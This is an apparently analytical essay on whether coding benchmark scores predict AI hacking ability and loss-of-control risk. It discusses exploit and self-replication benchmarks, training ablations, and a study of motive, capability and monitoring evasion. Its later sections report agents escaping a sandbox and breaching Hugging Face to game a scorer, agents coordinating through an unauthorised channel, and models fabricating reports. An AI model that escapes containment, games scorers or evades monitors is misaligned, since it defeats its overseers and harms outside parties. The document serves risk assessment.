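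A similar change had happened earlier in the year. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as a "step-change" over earlier leading models. They were most concerned that it could combine partial results into complete attacks. This was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access to the model. On Anthropic's capability index, the model was only about five months ahead of the trend.

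Coding scores also don't distinguish Opus 5 from Mythos 5. The two are almost equal on SWE-bench Verified and ProgramBench, and they score 162.1 and 161.3 on Anthropic's index, a difference well within the margin of error. But Mythos 5 completed a third more exploits, and Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be substantially behind in this skill. Anthropic kept some of its protections against hacking looser for Opus 5 than for Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, by allowing Opus 5 users to search source code for flaws.

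The two models were also close in AI research, but not on every task. Opus 5 did better on three of the six tests Anthropic reported and worse on the other three. It was 70% faster on a hard exercise in training a language model, but its error in forecasting a time series was 5.68, compared with 4.51 for Mythos 5 and 4.78 for the older Claude Opus 4.7.

Even two coding benchmarks can give conflicting results for models of this generation. Anthropic's card compares four models on SWE-Bench Pro and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination.

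| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% |

The three Claude models rank in the same order on both tests, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol moves from last to first. Someone deciding which company's model to watch most closely would get opposite answers from the two tests. Contamination and faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro may explain part of the reversal, as may real differences in what the models do well.

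### Models built for coding

If coding skill were the main source of hacking skill, models built for coding should be unusually good at hacking. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested a coding model from Meta, out of concern that strong coding ability might let a model automate parts of a cyberattack. The model did about as well as other open models, or worse, on tests of security knowledge and hacking challenges, and the report rated the risk "moderate". The report did not yet cover attempts to bring out more skill by training the model for attacks, so the results may understate what a determined attacker could do with it.

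By contrast, OpenAI's experience seems to link coding skill to cybersecurity risk. The first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. It did so as a precaution, without definite proof that the model could carry out a whole attack. OpenAI had also trained the model directly to find security flaws, so the rating doesn't show that ordinary coding skill was enough by itself to warrant it.

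### Self-replication

Hacking challenges test only some of the skills an agent would need to spread by itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025), at the UK's AI Security Institute, built *RepliBench* to test the rest. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover four stages: obtaining money and other resources, copying a model's files out of a secured computer, installing the copy on new machines, and keeping it running there.

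RepliBench tested five models on 20 families of tasks involved in self-replication. None of the models posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but they could do many of the steps. They rented computers from cloud providers, wrote programs that spread themselves, and copied model files out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and other companies require, and setting up copies that would keep running for long. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task, and on nine families when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

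Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at replication, had also set the record on SWE-bench Verified shortly before, which mildly supports the ordering claim. It matters more that the models succeeded mostly at tasks that resemble ordinary software work, such as setting up servers and writing scripts, and struggled with steps that SWE-bench doesn't test.

### Time horizons as a rival measure

METR's time horizon is the best-known alternative to a simple score. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then tests how often a model completes tasks of each length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

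This avoids the ceiling that keeps SWE-bench Verified from distinguishing the strongest models, as long as testers can keep finding longer tasks. The following table is an illustration based on the assumption that a model with a time horizon of *h* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*).

| Time horizon | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
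| 2 hours | 80% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 89% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 94% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 97% | 67% |

If the length of task a model can complete rose from 8 hours to 16, its score on a benchmark of half-hour tasks would rise by only 3 points. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are about half an hour long. The same improvement could matter a great deal for a danger that requires a long operation, such as spreading across many machines. In November 2025, Anthropic made a related prediction that models would soon solve every well-defined short task that a human expert can, but would still fail at much longer work.

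The time horizon also has problems. Its tasks are mainly software work, so it doesn't measure whether a model can pass an identity check. Testers need people to attempt very long tasks, which is slow and expensive. Its high correlations with other tests are partly due to METR's data spanning six years of models. It's a better guide than SWE-bench to how long a model can work alone, but nobody has shown that it ranks models of the same age more accurately on dangerous skills.

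Its clearest advantage is that researchers can apply the same method to a dangerous skill. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes how the firm Lyptus Research did this for hacking, with ten professional security experts. The length of attack tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had both reached about three hours, so GPT-5.3-Codex was not ahead of Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, despite its specialised training. If the recent pace held, models would reach about 13 hours within a year.

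These figures depend on how much computing a model may use. Lyptus allowed each model two million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in computing brought a similar gain in performance, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. An attacker who uses more computing than a test allowed could therefore get further with the same model than the test suggests. This applies to coding benchmarks as much as to direct tests of hacking, so a low score on either is less reassuring when the test allowed little computing.

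## Training experiments that change one skill and not the other

Training experiments can show whether improving one skill improves another. Researchers change one model's training in a known way and measure both skills. Correlations across models can't show this because they can reflect the models' release dates or sizes. If training can raise coding skill without raising hacking skill, or lower hacking skill without lowering coding skill, a coding score is a weak guide to danger wherever developers make such changes.

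If coding and hacking have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 in the one-factor model, training that raises general ability by one standard deviation raises coding by 0.9 and hacking by 0.8. Training that raises only coding-specific ability can also raise coding by 0.9, without raising hacking at all. Someone who sees only the coding score can't tell which kind of training raised it.

### CyberGym

A fair experiment needs a hacking test that works much like SWE-bench. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) built one from 1,507 real security flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws are memory-handling errors in programs written mostly in C and C++. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on many random inputs to find any that crash them.

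For each flaw, the agent receives a short description and the unrepaired code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The median codebase has about 387,000 lines, and the input must reach the faulty part before the program rejects it. The agent can try its input on the unrepaired program and revise it, whereas SWE-bench hides its tests.

A grading program then runs the input on the code from before and after the repair. The agent gets credit only if the old version crashes and the repaired version doesn't, which shows that the input triggered the right flaw. CyberGym grades this input with the same before-and-after comparison that SWE-bench uses to grade a repair.

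Triggering a crash is only an early step in an attack, so CyberGym doesn't measure whether an agent could take over a computer. But its scores are consistent with the results of a more realistic exercise, in which Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 projects for unknown flaws. GPT-5, which had scored higher on CyberGym, found 22 flaws, and GPT-4.1 found 7.

| Model | CyberGym tasks solved |
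|---|---|
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 22.0% (sample of 300 tasks) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.5% |
| Three models tuned for SWE-bench | 2.0% or less |

CyberGym scores have since risen fast. LLM Stats' *CyberGym* page lists 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, the best of seven models. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter from the summer of 2026, reports 96% for Microsoft's security model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash working with GPT-5.4. CyberGym is therefore close to saturation too, and the 2025 results are more useful as evidence about training than as a guide to current abilities.

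### Models tuned for SWE-bench

Developers had trained the three tuned models (SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B) to fix SWE-bench issues using OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. Wang and colleagues used the same scaffold for CyberGym, so unfamiliar tools can't explain the poor results. They concluded that the models' skill at fixing issues transferred poorly to security, and that CyberGym measures something SWE-bench doesn't.

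Model size could also explain the result. Each of the three has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and leading models are probably far larger. The tuned models were also strong coders only for their size. Their developers reported scores of roughly 20% to 37% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, at most about half of Claude Sonnet 4's 72.7%. The tuned models were therefore worse than Sonnet 4 at both coding and hacking, as the ordering claim predicts.

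Wang and colleagues didn't include CyberGym results for the same 32-billion-parameter models before tuning, so their comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of size. The two general-purpose open models they included, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3, are much bigger.

Real progress can also look negligible when scores are this close to zero. Suppose tuning had raised a model's CyberGym score from 0.5% to 2%. That would multiply its odds of success by about four, and the same change in odds on an easier test would take a model from 20% to 50%. The tuning might therefore have helped with hacking more than it appears from the raw scores.

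The tasks also differ in language and scope. The tuned models were trained on small Python repairs, while CyberGym requires an agent to follow data through a whole C or C++ program. A model trained on Python repairs might do just as badly at repairing C programs, in which case the result would be weak evidence about hacking in particular.

The results for o4-mini show that a low score need not mean low skill, because the model often ended the task early by stopping to ask the user for confirmation. GPT-5's score nearly tripled when it was allowed to reason at length, with no change in its training, while Claude Sonnet 4's score rose only slightly with longer reasoning.

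Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in two scaffolds designed for general coding and two designed for hacking competitions, with a similar budget for each. The model solved about the same share of tasks in all four. This supports the view that ordinary coding agents already have most of the tools this kind of security work requires, though the model often solved different tasks in different scaffolds.

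The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that training a small model to fix Python issues doesn't make it good at finding security flaws, but it can't show how much of the model's coding gain transferred to that skill. If low coding scores were used to rule out dangerous capability, models like this one would at worst cause false alarms.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two much larger models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI come closer to a proper experiment. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that was strong at coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card reports a score of 67.3% on DeepSWE, close to the 68.8% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5, though the two companies may have used different versions or settings.

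K3 was much worse at hacking than its DeepSWE score would have led people to expect. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, K3 produced no complete exploits for the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading models produced 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading US models reached step 28.5.

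One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Claude Fable, and that K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. A model trained this way could learn coding without learning much hacking if the answers included a lot of coding and little hacking. But weak hacking results don't prove distillation, since a company could produce the same pattern through its own choice of training tasks.

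In October, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text. Most of this post-training was reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. The two models have the same base and size, so differences between them mainly reflect the extra training.

The table combines Moonshot's figures with independent results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported by Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

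| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 13% | 67% |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 | Long coding tasks (Moonshot's own test) | 56.0% | 61.2% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59% | 61% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | A variant of CyberGym | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index | Finding and fixing security flaws | 41% | 64% |
| Moonshot's exploit test | Building working exploits | 33.3% | 81.0% |
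| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist exam questions | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 23% | 25% |

Hacking skill and command-line skill both rose sharply, and hacking skill rose much more than performance on exams or physics. This fits the idea that hacking depends on the ability to work through a practical task by trial and error. Of the three coding tests, only Terminal-Bench would have led someone to expect a big jump in hacking. Scores on SciCode and Moonshot's coding test rose by two to five points while the exploit score more than doubled.

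In July, K3 had high coding scores but could not complete an exploit. Three months later, more training had removed much of that weakness. A model that codes well but does badly on hacking tests may therefore need only a little more training to do well on them. This matters especially for open-weight models such as K3, because anyone who downloads the files can continue the training.

### Removing cyberattack material

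K3.1 Pro might have been even better at hacking if Moonshot had not tried to limit that ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit flaws rise steadily as post-training increased. The company traced this to security-related material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both when training the version it planned to release, but kept the general coding tasks.

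Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. An agent received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to build a working exploit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

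Supporters of coding scores can point out that K3.1 Pro still gained 47.7 points over K3 with the security material removed, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points it would have gained with that material included. Most of the hacking skill therefore seems to have come from training in coding and other practical work, as the argument from general ability predicts.

Critics can reply that Moonshot lowered hacking skill and still released a model that nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, scoring 65.7% to Opus's 66.4% in Moonshot's own comparison. Readers can't tell from a coding score whether a developer filtered the training data. A more thorough filter might widen the gap between coding and hacking skill, especially if a developer applied it from the start of training. Moonshot built on K3, which may already have learned from security material, and many ordinary bug fixes in a coding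 dataset also repair security flaws.

The drop may be mostly due to chance. All four published scores match a test with 21 tasks, of which the model solved 19, 17, 7 and 18. A multiple of 21 would also fit, but if there were only 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the filter. That is a drop of 9.5 points, and the standard error of the difference is at least √2/21, or 6.7 points. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is far too large to dismiss as chance.

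The coding results are also incomplete, because Moonshot's published scores are for the released model and need to be compared with scores for the unfiltered version. If filtering also lowered coding scores by several points, that would be evidence that the two skills are hard to separate. Unchanged scores would strengthen the case that the skills are separate, though the small hacking test would still limit that case.

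### What Anthropic says about its own training

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It also said that Opus 4.7 was less skilled at hacking than Mythos Preview but beat Opus 4.6 on a range of benchmarks. The Decoder described Opus 4.7 as a big leap in coding.

This confirms that a leading company considers the two skills separable enough to try, but it doesn't show how well the attempt worked. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview overall, so it would probably have been worse at hacking anyway. Measuring the intervention's effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without it. Anthropic also added safeguards that block dangerous requests, which limit what users can get from the model but don't change its underlying ability.

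By contrast, Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the model's hacking skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from DeepLearning.AI, makes the slightly stronger claim that the training included no security-related tasks. Anthropic later made a similar statement about Opus 5.

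The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) disputes this explanation, arguing that the jump probably came from reinforcement learning aimed directly at cybersecurity. This is a suspicion, formed without access to Anthropic's training records. Still, the Kimi case shows why a statement about intentions can't settle where the jump came from. Moonshot hadn't set out to build a hacking model either, according to Maier, yet it found security tasks in its own training mix. A company that trains on hundreds of kinds of task could easily teach some hacking without making it a goal.

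### Broad and narrow training

For general-purpose models, the experiments mostly support the link between coding and hacking. When a developer trains a large model on many kinds of practical work, its hacking skill also tends to rise, and removing the obvious security material has so far made only a modest difference. Moonshot's comparison is the best evidence for this because it included versions with and without that material. Anthropic's statements agree with it, but outsiders can't check them.

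The link between coding scores and hacking skill is much weaker for models trained narrowly to fix issues. Their coding scores probably overstate their hacking skill, although the CyberGym results don't show by how much. A developer could find out by training two copies of the same model, one on ordinary bug fixes, excluding security fixes, and the other on an equal amount of unrelated material. The developer could then test both copies on new coding and hacking tasks, in more than one programming language, to see how much of the coding gain carries over to hacking.

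None of these experiments tests a model trained heavily on hacking that remains poor at ordinary repairs, which is the case that would most weaken a rule-out test. Companies do build security specialists, such as MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, but that model scored 96% on CyberGym with help from a general-purpose model. Epoch AI notes that sceptics of Mythos Preview consider GPT-5.5, another general-purpose model, its equal on a range of hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and Mythos Preview about 78%. If the sceptics are right, a company that used these coding scores to decide which model needed a hacking test could have wrongly skipped GPT-5.5.

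## Willingness and opportunity: simulated failures and real incidents

Even a perfect test of hacking skill would not show whether a model will use that skill or have the opportunity to do damage. In November 2026 Huang and colleagues scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They multiplied the three scores and compared the product with how often each model failed in simulated loss-of-control scenarios. SWE-bench Verified was one of their measures of capability, so the study bears on whether coding scores indicate how likely a system is to cause harm.

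### How the three scores combine

The scores come from 29 tasks, which cover 13 aspects of behaviour.

| Factor | Aspects | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy | Choose between an AI and an equally competent person |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Fix the issues in SWE-bench Verified |
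| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Recognise whether a program is monitoring the agent |

Sycophancy means giving in to users to win their approval, and sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. Each task score runs from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues average the task scores within each aspect and the aspect scores within each factor, then multiply the three factor scores.

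SWE-bench Verified makes up only a sixth of the capability score. It is one of two autonomy tasks, alongside a test of self-replication, and autonomy is one of three aspects of capability. If a model with a capability score of 0.6 improved from 80% to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, its capability score would rise by 0.017 and its overall score by less than 3%.

An example with invented numbers shows how far two equally capable models can differ. Both have a capability score of 0.6 and a motive score of 0.4, but model A scores 0.3 for evasion and model B scores 0.6:

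- Model A: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.072
- Model B: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144

B's score is twice as high as A's. Even a perfect capability score of 1 would raise A's score only to 0.12, so on this scale no improvement in coding could make A as risky as B.

Multiplying the three factors makes sense if harm requires all of them. But Huang and colleagues average the aspects inside each factor, which lets one kind of ability make up for another. A model with no autonomy or hacking skill, but a score of 0.6 for weapons knowledge, would still get 0.2 for capability. It could hardly do any autonomous harm, because it couldn't carry out the steps.

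### The 400 simulated cases

Huang and colleagues could not safely observe a real loss of control, so they built 20 scenarios in isolated test environments. The scenarios fall into four groups of five:

- An agent expands its own abilities beyond what its developer allows.
- An agent undermines other programs that share its computer.
- An agent pursues a hidden aim while appearing to do its job.
- Several agents work together to get around limits that none could overcome alone.

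Each scenario has 20 versions that differ only in surface details, for a total of 400 cases. An older model, GPT-4.1, monitored the agents. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the monitor missed it.

Across the 13 models, the overall score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate. Huang and colleagues also scored each model separately for each scenario, using only the three aspects that the scenario combined. Across all 260 pairs of model and scenario, these scores correlated at 0.57 with the failure rate, with a range of 0.51 to 0.64 within the four groups. The overall scores therefore account for about 71% of the variation in the models' average failure rates, while the scenario-specific scores account for only 32% of the variation across models and scenarios. Some of that drop is expected because an average over 400 cases is less noisy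 than a rate based on 20.

Thirteen models are also a small sample. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Even that interval assumes the models are independent, but five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

Huang and colleagues don't report how well capability alone predicted failure, or how well SWE-bench Verified alone did. Either figure would be more useful for judging coding scores than the 0.84 correlation. If capability alone had a correlation of 0.8, measuring motive and evasion would have added little, whereas at 0.3 those two factors would have provided most of the predictive power. The study's comparisons between particular models do suggest that capability is not enough.

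### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro

Larger models and models that reason at length tended to have higher overall scores, but above a certain level of capability, the ranking no longer depended on capability alone. GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely, while the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to monitoring evasion.

Most of the models could tell when they were being monitored. The average score for situational awareness was 0.71, compared with 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising monitoring but rarely acted against it, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so much more readily. Their coding scores don't reflect this difference in behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 all scored between 76.2% and 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified in the comparison that Anthropic published with Sonnet 4.6.

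Two models with very different coding ability can also have similar overall scores. Qwen3-14B, a small older model, was much worse than the others at acting autonomously and hacking, but its overall score was comparable to MiniMax-M2.5's. MiniMax-M2.5 scores 55.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark from Deng and colleagues, which is almost the same as GPT-5.2's 55.6%. The comparison of Qwen3-14B with MiniMax-M2.5 is less convincing than that of GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro, because Qwen3-14B's overall score includes credit for weapons knowledge that it may be unable to use.

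The study's best evidence comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 1,000 examples of good behaviour for each of its three worst motives. The model's failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.5%.

Better supervision also helped. When the researchers told the monitor which kinds of evasion the original model was best at, the failure rate fell from 32% to 30% with no change to the model. Using this monitor with the retrained model brought the rate down to 22%. In two of the four groups of scenarios, the better-informed monitor reduced failures by 11 and 5 points. These drops are too large to be consistent with the overall average unless failures became more common in at least one of the other groups.

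### Obedience and other problems with the simulations

Each scenario combines one motive, one kind of capability and one kind of evasion, all from the same 13 aspects that the scores measure. A high correlation therefore shows that tests of the separate aspects predict what happens when the same researchers combine them. It is weaker evidence about accidents that arise in other ways.

Some of the prompts also pushed models towards the harmful aim. In one published example, the instructions told an agent to keep a hidden copy of malware that it was supposed to destroy. In another, the instructions listed shutting down rivals among the ordinary ways to compete for a computer's resources. Gemini 3 Pro then shut down other programs to free memory. A model that follows instructions closely would fail such tests more often, even if it never did such things unprompted. Obedience could also inflate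 the correlation, because sycophancy counts towards the motive score.

The results are still relevant, because autonomous harm includes damage by a system that obeys a malicious user. But they are better evidence about misuse than about a model that sabotages its developer on its own initiative.

A few of the motive tests are questionable too. For example, one of the two measures of curiosity is how often a model asks a clarifying question when a user's request is ambiguous. Asking raises the model's score for misaligned motive, even though it is usually the right thing to do.

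Models may also behave differently when they believe they are in a simulation. A model that suspects a test might avoid the harmful action and so appear safer than it is. The same belief can also make a model more willing to do harm. Mythos 5 attacked a real person's project after wrongly reasoning that the people involved were simulated.

### Whether willingness rises with ability

Huang and colleagues found some evidence that more capable models are also more willing to do harm. They tested three Qwen models with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Reasoning generally made the models more capable, especially at acting autonomously, and raised their misaligned-motive scores by 18–33%.

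If reasoning raises capability by 10% and motive by 25% and leaves evasion unchanged, the overall score rises by 37.5%. A coding score would correctly indicate an increase in risk but would understate its size. But the evidence is narrow because all three models come from one family. The increase was also largest for pro-AI bias, and it isn't clear that a model that favors an AI over an equally competent person is more likely to commit sabotage.

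Longer tasks also link ability to harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods. Its persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

This can happen even if a model's willingness stays the same. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 probability of doing something harmful at each opportunity, independent of the others. The probability of at least one harmful act is then about 1% if people give the model a short task with 10 opportunities, and about 39% if they give it a long task with 500.

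Models that are better at coding are not always more willing to misbehave. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as state of the art in coding at its release, and its preliminary audit found that the model appeared to misbehave less often than any other recent leading model, including the older and less capable Opus 4. Anthropic was judging its own product, so the comparison with other companies' models needs some caution. But the result fits the experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, in which training changed behaviour without much effect on ability. The link between willingness and coding skill depends on how a developer trains a model, and it may differ between companies.

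### Attacks that people directed

Real incidents don't have the artificial prompts of a simulation. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

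Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a flaw and preparing an attack. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. People chose the targets and decided which stolen data to keep. The operation therefore fits the definition of autonomous harm, even though the group supplied the motive and misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

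The case supports the argument that fixing software and attacking it require similar abilities. The group mostly used existing open-source security tools and wrote little specialised malware. Claude planned, operated the tools, wrote code and interpreted the results, much as a coding agent does when it repairs a bug.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting stolen login details that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. SWE-bench would not detect this problem or Opus 4.8's false reports about its monitoring.

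In an earlier case, which Anthropic identified in June 2025 and called "vibe hacking", a criminal used a coding agent for extortion. People directed that operation much more closely than the later, larger campaign, so it is a borderline case of autonomous harm. Better models may explain part of the difference, but so may the attackers, since GTG-1002 was well funded and built its own software to coordinate many copies of Claude.

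Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the espionage campaign which version of Claude was used in either case, so the model's coding score is unknown for both. If the spies used Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, the campaign shows that a model scoring in the low seventies on SWE-bench Verified could do most of the work of an intrusion, but not whether a model scoring 50% would have failed.

### Harm that nobody ordered

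The most serious known case without a malicious user happened in July 2026, during a safety test. OpenAI was running several models on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such work (OpenAI, 2026). Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The prototype was the main driver of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

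METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' records. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages through an unauthorised channel, and that 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get it to accept those answers as genuine.

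Difficulty seems to have driven much of this behaviour. The hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed, so a hard task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI found that models behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power to spend on it. A more capable model might therefore have less reason to cheat on a fixed set of tasks, because fewer of them would be impossible for it, but in practice developers give stronger models harder tests.

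Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI found that unintended communication between agents rose sharply during training. If training also made the agents more capable, as it normally does, ability and unwanted behaviour increased together in this case.

How Sol compares with Mythos 5 depends on which public coding benchmark is used. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol scored 64.6% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, The Decoder reports 88.8% for Sol and 88.0% for Mythos 5. Both models took part in serious incidents in July. Someone who relied on SWE-Bench Pro would have considered Sol much less capable than Mythos 5, and nobody outside OpenAI could have assessed the prototype at all.

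A more specific warning came on 26 June, when *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's own documentation described Sol as sometimes cheating. That information about propensity described what happened in July better than any coding score could. OpenAI's direct assessment of hacking ability was also informative, but it didn't single out Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) treats Sol and the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, as High risk in cybersecurity. Sol's involvement depended partly on which model OpenAI happened to be testing.

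On 20 September, a different OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent reached a public chatbot service despite the company's restrictions. The incident is more a warning sign than a case of serious damage. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the system as an internal research model, so it too has no public coding score.

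| Incident | System | Known coding score | Who set the harmful aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, identified June 2025 | A coding agent using Claude | None | A criminal |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Claude Code, version not named | None | A state-sponsored group |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI prototype | None | Nobody |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro | Nobody |
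| Attempted supply-chain attack, July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro | Nobody |
| Limited internet access, September 2026 | OpenAI research model | None | Nobody |

### Changing what a model can reach

After these incidents, OpenAI reduced its models' opportunities to do damage. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported later that month that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. All of these measures could change how likely a model is to cause harm without changing its SWE-bench score.

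A company can also decide how closely to supervise a model based on how capable it is. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would more strictly monitor reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. This is a sensible use of capability measurements because they help a company decide where to focus its safety work.

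Such a policy could weaken the link between coding scores and incidents, or reverse it. If the strongest models have the least freedom and the closest supervision, a weaker model with more access could cause more damage. Customers could strengthen the link by trusting strong models with more access.

### Why incidents can't yet rank systems

The table contains only two systems with known coding scores, too few to test any relationship. Suppose one system is twice as likely as another to cause an incident and people use both equally. If there are three incidents in total, there is about a 26% chance that the safer system caused most of them. With 25 incidents, that chance falls to about 4%.

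Even counting incidents is difficult. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident, as two because two models took part, or as 700 because 700 agents did. The agents influenced one another through their messages, so counting it as 700 would greatly exaggerate the independent evidence.

Popular systems also have more chances to appear in the record. A system that causes one incident per million tasks and does 10 million tasks a year will cause about ten incidents a year. A system that causes one per 100,000 tasks but does only 100,000 tasks a year will cause about one. A simple count would make the first system look ten times as dangerous, even though the second is ten times as dangerous per task.

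The record also depends on who investigates and publishes. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so its reports can't show whether criminals prefer another company's model. A September 2026 misuse report from Anthropic covers dozens of labelled groups, which may reflect careful investigation as much as heavy misuse. Nobody has a similar view of how people use open-weight models, because people can run them privately on their own computers.

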